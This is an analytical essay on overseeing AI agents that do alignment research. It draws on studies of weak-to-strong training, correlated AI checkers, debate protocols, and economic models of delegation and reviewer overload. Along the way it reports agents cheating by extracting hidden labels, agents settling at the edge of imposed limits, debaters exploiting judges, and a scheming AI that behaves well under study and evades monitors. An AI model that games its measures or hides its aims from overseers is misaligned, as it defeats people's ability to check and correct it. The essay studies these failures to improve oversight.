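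The August monitors may have missed some cases, so the true share may be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested how well AI models find the exact commands that amount to cheating in long research records, some from a task based on the April study. The best model scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed commands and false alarms. The score can't be used as a miss rate for the August monitors, because most of the cheating in the test was artificial and finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong. If the monitors missed a third of the cases, the true share would be 3.7%.

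That rate would still be low, but the search keeps only the best result. If just one of 150 methods cheated successfully, the rate would be less than 1%, yet that method could be the one at the top of the leaderboard. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audit are therefore stronger evidence for the August results than the low rate of cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that optimized harder for its score might.

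### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the rest of the August study, a capable model trained much weaker ones. A lab that wants each generation of AI to align the next needs weaker models to train stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten faults together, as measured by Petri.

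In about 60 hours, the AI system tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

These numbers favor the agent because it searched for the highest score on this particular audit, while Anthropic's production training has to prepare a model for many situations that the audit leaves out. Chen and colleagues say that the finding does not apply directly to overall alignment, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. Even so, a model did most of the work of correcting known faults in a stronger successor in less than three days.

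### Who decided what

In the April study, the researchers made several decisions besides proposing research directions, and some of these shaped the results more than the starting directions did. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, took a different view in the newsletter *Import AI 454*, calling proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played." If that were right, the August results would leave people with no meaningful role.

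| Decision | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People |
| Starting direction | People, in vague terms | AI; human ideas made no difference |
| Method and experiments | AI | AI |
| Measure of success | People, except where agents got round it | People |
| Acceptance of a method | People | AI monitors and a scoring program, under people's rules |
| Release | Not part of the study | Not part of the study |

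The agents had real authority over methods. Nobody could have studied 1,601 proposals closely, and the researchers didn't judge which ideas were promising before letting the agents proceed. This resembles rubber-stamping, but the researchers gave up less control than an uninformed principal does in Aghion and Tirole's model. They could check each method's outcome without understanding the method, because the score gave them hard information about the faults it measured.

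The researchers' choice of measure could determine whether the agents' work was useful. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents working on prompt injection a single benchmark instead of several, but left them just as free to choose their methods. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two benchmarks the agents had not seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other.

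In a longer experiment on a larger model, twelve agents tried to reduce ten faults at once. A model that refuses almost everything looks very safe on a test of harmful behaviour, so the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. The best model that met this rule scored 21.6, while the best that broke it scored 48. Without the rule, a much less helpful model would have topped the leaderboard.

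The winning model only just passed. The lower end of its estimated refusal score was exactly at the limit of 1.024, and the winner of a similar experiment cleared its limit by 0.001. A biased agent likewise chooses an option at or near its cap. This may also explain why instruction-following fell by up to 12 points under a rule that allowed about that much. The agents showed no sign of trying to damage instruction-following, but they had no reason to preserve more of it than the rule required. People who set such a limit should expect a result close to it, and should therefore choose a limit that they would accept as the result.

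In April, researchers kept the right to choose the measure but lost some control over what it measured. They had decided to score agents on learning from a weak teacher. Once an agent could extract labels from the server, its score partly measured how well it did that. The researchers regained control by finding the hacks and disqualifying the entries, which they could do because they understood the tasks well enough to recognise a shortcut.

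Li and colleagues studied an AI choosing the measure openly by asking an agent to build benchmarks for other research agents, with different amounts of human help. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent designed alone, which leaves almost no room to tell a good model from a better one. Another benchmark tested whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version for which a person specified the topic in a sentence, and 66 on the version for which a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. On another topic the difference was smaller, at 91 and 84.

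A harder test is not always better, and the agent had only one run without help. But other problems with its benchmarks were plain mistakes. In one draft, the models taking the test could read files that contained the answers. They got perfect scores, as they would have on a test that was too easy, so the agent could not have found the fault from the scores alone.

This may explain why human direction helped Meta's agent and not Anthropic's. An agent that starts with a poor training method soon gets a low score and tries something else, so its starting point matters less as the search goes on. But if it chooses a poor measure, its scores may not reveal the mistake. Human advice is then most useful for choosing the measure, since no score can correct that choice, and people also most need to keep real authority over it.

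By August, the researchers had also handed over decisions about which individual methods to accept. They wrote the rules, AI monitors decided whether code complied, and a program ranked the results. In the experiment with Sonnet 5, the agent also chose the data for training a stronger model. Anthropic still decided what to release, and neither study tested what would happen if that decision were based mainly on an agent's evidence.

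### What the results leave open about fuzzy work

Both teams say they chose their problems because they could score the results. Anthropic describes the April problem as unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in such research can pass human review unnoticed.

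The April study depended on PGR, a score the researchers could calculate only because they had the correct labels, which they hid from the agents. They needed the labels to measure how well the student would do with them. People who supervise a system that knows more than they do will not have correct labels, and could not tell a method with a PGR of 0.97 from one with a PGR of 0.23.

Anthropic hopes that a good enough weak-to-strong method would help with this, because a lab could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. This is reasonable to try, but the April agents' best method did half as well on code as on maths, and the researchers found that out only because they had correct labels for both. If they used the method to train a judge of research plans, they would need another way to check whether it had worked.

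The August loop has a similar limit. It works on faults that already have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues expect that some dangerous faults will be too new or too rare to have one. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A lab can't try 150 methods in two days if each test takes a week, so progress on those faults could be slow even with very capable agents.

Even for faults with good benchmarks, higher benchmark scores may eventually stop making a model much safer. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different parts of the leaderboard, on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. The middle methods had already achieved nearly all the improvement, although the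 agents went on raising their benchmark scores. With so few methods, the researchers can't tell whether the benefit levels off. If it does, a lab that looked only at the leaderboard would wrongly think its model was still getting safer.

Neither study measured how well people judge an agent's research without a score to go by, which is what an overseer of fuzzy work has to do. The August material would allow a first test, because the agent wrote a paper on every method before anyone knew the result. A lab could show experienced researchers a sample of these papers, ask which methods worked, and compare their answers with the scores. If the researchers did little better than chance on problems as well understood as sycophancy, they would have no good reason to trust their judgement of a paper on whether the next model is scheming.

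## Using AI to check AI research

An overseer who can't judge a paper on scheming could ask a second AI to check it. In economic terms, the second AI is an intermediary, with its own knowledge and its own degree of congruence with her. If it only tells her that the paper is sound, she has soft information and must trust two systems instead of one. If it points to a line of code that ruins the experiment, she has hard information, because she can look at the line herself, and this gives her some real authority over the result.

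A bare verdict can still be useful, but only if the checker's mistakes differ from the researcher's. (Treating the checker as an intermediary in this way is an inference from the economics of authority, not a result in Aghion and Tirole's article.)

### What a second checker adds

In the earlier case, nine results in ten are sound and a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, so the overseer needs a check that catches about 91% of bad results. A checker that misses 20% of them isn't good enough, so she adds another with the same miss rate and accepts only results that both checkers pass.

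If the two checkers err independently, they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of bad results together. If they make identical mistakes, they still miss 20%. In between, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation ρ | Bad results that both miss | Enough for the overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Yes |
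| 0.3 | 8.8% | Just |
| 0.5 | 12% | No |
| 1 | 20% | No |

The pair is good enough only if the correlation is below about 0.32. Above that, she should refuse everything, as she would with one checker or none.

Adding more checkers soon stops helping. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, implies that K equally correlated judges are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent judges, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two. In the study, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

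The checker may also make the same mistakes as the researcher, especially if both are the same model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a checker that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. A lab that used one model as both researcher and checker, but tested the checker on other models' mistakes, would overestimate how many of the researcher's mistakes it would catch.

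### How different are different models?

A checker from another company is less independent than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

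Forecasting shows the loss more clearly, because forecasters often average their estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. The models are now old, but the trend towards similar mistakes gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

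Using a different type of AI system as the checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised decision model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the standard for independent software verification requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they use the same AI model. The paper therefore recommends measuring the independence of each pair of systems. A lab could do this by giving both systems the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss.

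*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%, so even this mixed pair missed more than four errors in ten. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A cheap outside model was no better than the original. The study is small, has one author, and has incomplete records for some sessions.

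Partial independence can still be valuable. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They had AI agents write 48 versions and ran each on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of all possible trios had no failures.

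Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This is a bad sign for fuzzy research questions, where the ambiguity is usually in the question itself. A reviewer from another model family reduces correlated errors but does not supply the missing standard of what is correct, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out for code.

### How debate and decomposition divide a hard question

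Scalable oversight tries to get more from a second AI than its verdict. The best-known protocol is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Suppose the overseer has to decide whether an experiment would expose a dishonest model. A debate might go like this:

1. The AI that designed the experiment argues that it would, partly because the model could not tell that it was being tested.
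2. A critic AI attacks the step it considers weakest. It objects that the instructions contain a phrase that never occurs in ordinary use.
3. The designer answers the objection or concedes it.
4. The overseer searches a sample of ordinary use for the phrase, and rules on that point alone.

Debate lets a human judge assess one small claim instead of a whole argument that she couldn't assess herself. This may greatly reduce how much she has to check. If every claim in an argument rests on two smaller claims, ten levels down there are 1,024 claims, but a debate follows a single path of ten steps to one of them. She can ignore the rest as long as the critic would have attacked any false claim among them. Debate therefore depends on a critic that can find flaws and has an incentive to reveal them.

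In *recursive decomposition*, people or AI systems work without an opponent. They break the question into sub-questions, answer them separately and combine the answers. In iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes briefly, developers use the combined answers to train an AI on the original hard question. The trained AI can help with harder questions in the next round.

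Without a critic to pick out the weakest point, every answer has to be right. If an argument depends on 30 sub-questions and each answer independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 30 are correct is 74%.

### Sub-questions that stay hard

These protocols work best when splitting a question leads to something a person can check, such as whether a phrase appears in a file. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will always happen in alignment research. One of their sub-questions is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether agent N+1 is scheming. Experts could disagree about that however many times someone divided it, but existing protocols rely on one person being able to answer each sub-question correctly.

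Decomposition is still worthwhile if the sub-questions are easier than the original, even if they are not easy. But it may not be enough. Carlsmith gives the example of a huge team of ordinary online workers, who probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research even if they divided up the work and AI systems debated the main points. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers have a much better chance of evaluating work at the level of the best human experts, because the gap between the evaluators and the work is smaller.

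Combining the answers is a separate difficulty. Debate usually treats an argument as deductive, so the conclusion holds if every step does, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. Suppose an assessment is wrong only if two tests are both misleading, and each test has a 10% chance of being misleading. The assessment is wrong 1% of the time if the tests are independent, but could be wrong 10% of the time if they share a flaw. The overseer can therefore answer every sub-question correctly and still underestimate the risk tenfold by assuming the tests are independent, just as ten papers that share an assumption can mislead her.

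A critic could point out that the tests may share a flaw, but the overseer would then have to estimate how likely that is, which is the kind of judgement she was trying to avoid. Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing the evidence. One agent would produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensation. People would have fewer studies to check and fewer dependencies to consider, but they would still need to ask whether the original conclusions were right, since an agent could accurately predict a mistaken conclusion.

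*Automation collapse* raises two older worries about scalable oversight. The first is that a model may know an argument is wrong but be unable to show a person where the error is, so the honest side of a debate can lose. The second is that human judgement has systematic errors, which repeated questioning doesn't remove.

### What happened in experiments with debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. They asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar area of science or technology. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic.

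Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate was the most accurate, at 65.3%. These are real gains, but guessing would get 50%, and an overseer who was right 58% or even 65% of the time would not be nearly accurate enough for a dangerous decision.

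The single-adviser setup represents reasonably well an overseer who can consult only the AI researcher. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges became less accurate because they agreed with a single adviser more often as it became more capable.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, although that drop could be due to chance.

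Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, and let the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the proposer, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

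The judges in those two pairings also checked less for themselves. When they heard only the proposer, they had done some verification of their own in 67% to 82% of the cases they judged correctly. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%. They summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. An uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model likewise investigates less when she has a capable agent to rely on, although in these pairings the critic was no better informed than the judge.

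Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique brought nearly all the benefit of a full debate. A lab could therefore begin with one critique per result, which takes much less work. It should first measure whether the critic is better than the overseer and whether the overseer checks the critic's claims. Because the study covered only five pairings, measuring these first is more a sensible precaution than an established rule.

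A lab can also use debate to train the AI researcher. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25, so each gained only at the other's expense.

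Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points because, without correct answers to check against, a lab cannot see when accuracy begins to fall and so does not know when to stop training.

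The critic also needed supervision. When the researchers did not limit the length of its critiques, it soon won almost every debate. A word limit fixed this but also restricted what the critic could explain. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless people design the rules to prevent it. They could see that their rules worked because mathematics problems have known answers.

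The solver and critic here were the same model, as were the two debaters in Carro and colleagues' study. Opposed rewards give a critic a reason to reveal flaws it can find, but they don't help it find flaws that neither side can see. Debate can therefore reduce the congruence problem more easily than the problem of shared blind spots.

### Judging the output or trusting the process

An AI checker judges research much more accurately when it can see how the research was done. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested this on projects by two systems that carry out machine learning research from idea to paper. For each of four faults, such as trying many methods and reporting only the winner, the researchers collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault. An AI checker that read only the paper was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the code and the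 full logs, it was right 74.0% of the time.

If one paper in ten has such a fault and the overseer accepts every paper the auditor passes, auditing from the paper alone would achieve almost nothing, because 9.6% of accepted papers would still be faulty. Giving the auditor the logs and code as well would cut that share to 3.3%, but the auditor would also reject 30% of the sound papers.

Scientific conferences have tried AI review on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at a major AI conference that produced all its AI reviews in less than a day. Survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites pilots at two other conferences, where 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. An author can confirm a gap in a proof, so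 this is useful, hard information. But such surveys cover only the flaws that reviewers found, and an overseer also needs to know how many they missed.

In practice, people combine Carlsmith's process-focused evaluation with *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the research itself. For example, a detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. The same details would prove nothing if the suspect could invent any story effortlessly. Similarly, a code reviewer who is good at catching honest mistakes may miss a bug that a colleague has deliberately hidden, so how far to trust the review depends on what the reviewer knows about the colleague.

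The earlier threshold shows how much process evidence can make up for a weaker check. Process evidence raises p, the chance that a result is sound before anyone checks it, and a higher p lowers the share of bad results that the check must catch.

| Chance p that a result is sound before checking | Share of bad results a check must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91% |
| 0.95 | 81% |
| 0.98 | 51% |
| 0.99 | none |

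Trust in the process can fully replace checking only in the bottom row of the table. To reach that row, the overseer might study how the AI behaves as tasks get harder, or use tools that examine its internal workings. Carlsmith notes that if such tools could reliably show what an AI was trying to do, the overseer would have strong evidence of its good faith even on work she couldn't judge.

A scheming AI would undermine this evidence, because it could behave well whenever it expected people to be studying it. People would then have to rely entirely on checking its output, which could contain errors designed to escape notice. Some models have evaded AI monitors in tests. Carlsmith finds the idea of getting research from a scheming AI frightening and considers it a temporary measure at best. He is more hopeful about using such an AI for experiments than for conceptual work.

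The overseer also needs process evidence about the checker. An older, weaker model is an attractive checker because it has a longer record and may be less likely to scheme. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to detect solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, and found that judges miss shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve. So the checkers that people know best may be the least able to follow the newest AI researcher's work.

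### Why testing does not remove the human work

A lab might hope to avoid most of these judgements by testing what the AI produces. *Automation collapse* argues that this leaves people with much the same work as before. It compares three ways to develop an alignment method:

- **People write the method** and AI fills in details, such as labelling thousands of a model's internal features.
- **AI writes the method** and people judge it by the results of tests they understand.
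- **AI writes the method** and people check the method itself, including the AI's explanation of why it works.

People who test an AI-written method without understanding it still need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would fail the tests. That requires an argument about the whole arrangement: what the agent can do, where it works, how hard it optimises and what the tests measure. A method that people wrote themselves needs the same sort of argument, which faces the same objections. In this sense, testing an AI-written method "collapses" into using a human-written scheme in which the AI has supplied some of the details.

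A commenter on the post put the point more simply. To learn whether a process is safe, you can study its design or run it and examine its output. Either way, you need an argument that what you saw implies safety. One of the post's authors welcomed this as a clean alternative.

Anthropic's August study fits this description, though the post predates it. No amount of automated searching could show that the researchers had chosen the right benchmarks or the right limit on lost ability.

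The collapse means that a lab should write its safety argument before the agents start, and subject it to the same scrutiny as any human proposal. Adding an AI checker doesn't change this, because the argument has to cover the checker too. The collapse is not an argument against automation, which could still make research much faster.

Checking the method directly avoids the collapse but is much harder for people. Suppose an agent reports that it has made a model misbehave in a realistic situation. The agent may have tried thousands of rewordings before finding one that happened to make the model misbehave, in which case the result would be weak evidence of the model's aims. To tell the difference, the overseer would have to understand in detail how the agent built the situation.

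*Automation collapse* recommends asking whether less automation would be enough. If a lab has a good argument that its tests would catch any unsafe method an agent might invent, the argument may also work for a narrower procedure that people designed, such as training one model to provoke bad behaviour in another. Weaker models could run such a procedure, and people could analyse it more easily. The lab would lose some of the agents' inventiveness but gain a safety argument that the overseer can follow herself.

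## Why human checking weakens: workload, deadlines and vigilance

An overseer who can follow a safety argument still needs the time and patience to read it closely. AI agents produce results faster than people can study them, and labs want quick decisions. If nearly all the results are sound, careful reading also starts to feel like wasted effort. These pressures lower E, the probability that she learns what a proposal is worth, even if she is as competent as ever.

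### Ten projects and one overseer

Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a principal with m subordinates, each working on a separate problem. Their example is the conglomerates of the 1960s, whose headquarters were said to control more units than they could understand. The principal's disutility now depends on her total attention, so she investigates each project up to the point where

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(mE).

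The left-hand side is the same as for one project, but the right-hand side is higher because attending to one project is harder when she is already attending to the others.

In the earlier example, α = 0.6, c_P = 2, and the AI agent's effort stays at 0.9 whatever the overseer does. The overseer's effort on each project, E, falls from 0.23 with one project to 0.023 with ten, because she spreads the same total attention over all of them.

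| Projects | Agent's effort | E for each project | Agent decides | Overseer's payoff per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed at 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 10 | fixed at 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 1 | responds | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10 | responds | 0.021 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

If subordinates work harder when left alone, they make up for their boss's absence, and her payoff per project rises. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always be somewhat overloaded, with more subordinates than would be worth the boss's attention if everybody's behaviour stayed the same. Subordinates believe that an overloaded boss won't interfere, whereas they wouldn't believe one who merely promised to play golf instead.

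If an AI agent works equally hard either way, this reason for accepting overload disappears. The overseer's payoff per project then falls as she takes on more projects, but only slightly, because approving a project unread already brings her 0.54. Her own investigation adds about 0.05 in total, whether she oversees one project or ten. The model assumes that a wrong approval does no damage. Under that assumption, it still implies that a lab should run more agents as long as each costs less than 0.54.

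Take instead the earlier case in which nine results in ten are sound and a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. The overseer has 40 hours a week and divides them evenly. Every two hours she spends on a result halves her chance of missing a fault in it, and she never rejects a sound result. (The speed is invented for illustration.)

| Results reviewed | Hours for each | Bad results caught | Total value of approving what passes |
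|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | nearly all | 0.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 99.9% | 1.78 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 99.0% | 2.41 |
| 4 | 10 | 96.9% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 8 | 93.8% | 1.41 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 90.1% | −0.49 |
| 10 | 4 | 75.0% | −15.75 |

She does best with three. With six, her check falls below the 91% she needs, so she should refuse everything. If ten results arrive, she should review three properly and refuse the other seven unread. That wastes some computing time, but her time is worth far more. The best number depends on how fast she works, but when errors are dangerous, the workload model supports running fewer projects, or at least accepting fewer results.

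The overseer also has to decide which three to read. Aghion and Tirole cite an observation that General Electric's corporate office in the 1980s managed its mature businesses largely through budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in fields such as aerospace and medical equipment, where good incentives were harder to design. An overseer could similarly let a program check benchmark scores and spend her time on results that a score can't verify.

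### Why the workload grows

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, argues that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether the result was right. The paper concludes that companies will find it profitable to use unverified work, because others bear part of any harm.

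The hourly rates from Anthropic's August study give a rough idea of the temptation to skip checks. Suppose an experiment takes an agent ten hours ($40) and a researcher two hours to check ($300). For the price of one checked experiment, the lab could run 8.5 unchecked ones. If the agent's cost then fell to $4 and the cost of checking halved to $150, it could run 38.5. The lab would give up more unchecked research for each check, even though checking had become cheaper.

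Programming shows how quickly the volume of work to check can rise. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in Montoro's (2026) *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The June figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* were lower, at just over 80% of the code and an eightfold increase per engineer.

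The difference may reflect what was counted rather than growth, since the June figures counted code merged into the company's production codebase, while the filing does not define a "contribution". The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that Anthropic's leaders already put Claude's share above 90% in June if they included scripts and experimental code. More code is also not the same as more useful work. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a roughly fourfold gain in output.

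None of these figures measures how much code people read. But an engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read everything as closely after an eightfold increase. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes. This helps, but in a retrospective test the company found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

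Hiring more reviewers may only delay the point at which they fall behind. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares the time reviewers have with their workload, which is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage a year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount, the workload must eventually exceed capacity. With 30% growth and no further hiring, doubling the initial capacity postpones that moment by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works better, and a limit on submissions can stop the part of the growth that comes from their number.

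The growth rate is an assumption. Naito also writes about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work. A lab decides how many agents it runs, so it can limit the amount of work to be checked much more easily than a patent office can.

Extra reviewers may also rely on each other. Aghion and Tirole consider several principals who share the benefit of a decision equally, each of whom can learn the answer for the whole group. With the fixed-effort agent above, a single reviewer learns the answer with probability 0.23. When two reviewers share the benefit, each learns it with probability only 0.10, and the chance that at least one of them does is 0.20. With five reviewers, that chance is 0.18. The result depends on how the effort required rises as a reviewer tries to learn more. If each reviewer can easily learn a certain amount but no more, extra reviewers do help. Still,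 a lab that hires reviewers would be wise to make each one answerable for particular results.

A lab that tracks only the number of errors its reviewers find may not notice when they are overloaded. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 results, of which 2% are bad, and catch 90% of the bad ones. They find 18 errors and miss two. If the volume triples and they catch only 30%, they still find 18 errors but miss 42.

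There is evidence that less time makes reviewers more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Deadlines

In Aghion and Tirole's model of urgency, the principal begins to investigate a project only after the agent proposes it. Once approved, the project benefits her every week until week T, when something better replaces it. In a lab, T might be the number of weeks until a new AI model makes the result obsolete.

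She can approve the project unread and expect αB a week, or investigate first and get nothing in the meantime. If she finds the answer, she gets B a week from then on. Suppose that she finds it at a constant rate of h per week and that she values later weeks as much as earlier ones. Waiting loses αB a week. It also gives her a chance h of gaining (1 − α)B in each of the weeks that remain. She stops checking at week S, when the two are equal:

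αB = h(1 − α)B(T − S), so S = T − α/((1 − α)h).

This is a simplified case. Aghion and Tirole assume that the rate of discovery falls as she goes on, and that she prefers earlier benefits.

With α = 0.6 and h = 0.5, the last term is three weeks, so she stops checking three weeks before the project becomes obsolete, however long the project lasts.

| Horizon T | Weeks of checking | Chance that she finds the answer |
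|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 7 | 97% |
| 4 weeks | 1 | 39% |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 0% |

Cutting the horizon from ten weeks to four therefore raises the chance of an uninformed approval from 3% to 61%. Greater trust has a similar effect. With α = 0.9, the last term is 18 weeks, so she approves any shorter project immediately. With α = 0.2, the term is half a week, so she checks a four-week project for three and a half weeks.

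The formula also shows why an agent might gain by submitting late. Suppose it holds back a ten-week project until week six. The overseer has four weeks left, checks for one and approves in week seven, when she would have given up checking anyway. Waiting doesn't delay the agent's approval, but it makes her much less likely to have found the answer. Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent whose project serves the principal badly might delay for this reason, so the principal should examine late proposals more closely. An AI agent could cause the same problem unintentionally by running experiments until the deadline. A lab can prevent this by setting an earlier deadline for the agent than for the decision.

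The urgency model supports longer horizons, which a lab can create by delaying its next AI model. The lab could also require a minimum review period. With a four-week horizon, an overseer who had to check for up to three weeks instead of one would find the answer 78% of the time instead of 39%. Her expected payoff would fall by about 5%, from 2.49 to 2.36 (in units of B). That is a small loss if some unread approvals might do harm that the urgency model leaves out.

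If approving projects unread does harm on average, a human checker should refuse any project she doesn't understand by the deadline. The deadline then weakens her checking mainly by making it harder to refuse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as a claim by Anthropic that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by having its AI improve its own successors. A lab that believes this will find it hard to refuse a result it needs for its next model.

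### When the AI is usually right

Having time to check is not enough if people stop paying attention. In the model by Athey and colleagues, people put in less effort as the AI improves. Let q be the probability that the AI finds the lab's best option, and let x be the human's effort, which equals the probability that the human learns the payoffs. The human's favourite option gives the lab a share α of its best payoff.

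If the AI has the right to decide, x = 1 − q in the simple case that the paper works out. The lab's payoff is

q + (1 − q)xα = q + (1 − q)²α.

If α is 0.9, the human makes full effort without an AI, and the lab gets 0.90. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the human's effort x falls to 0.2 and the lab gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.84, so adding the AI leaves the lab worse off. The lab breaks even only when the AI is right about 89% of the time.

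The lab could give the human the right to decide, so that the AI's choice goes ahead only if the human has found nothing. The human's effort is then x = 1 − βq, where β is the share of the human's best payoff that the human would get from the AI's choice. If β is 0.5, effort rises to 0.6 and the lab gets 0.86. If β is 0.9, effort is 0.28 and the lab gets 0.83, slightly less than when the AI decides.

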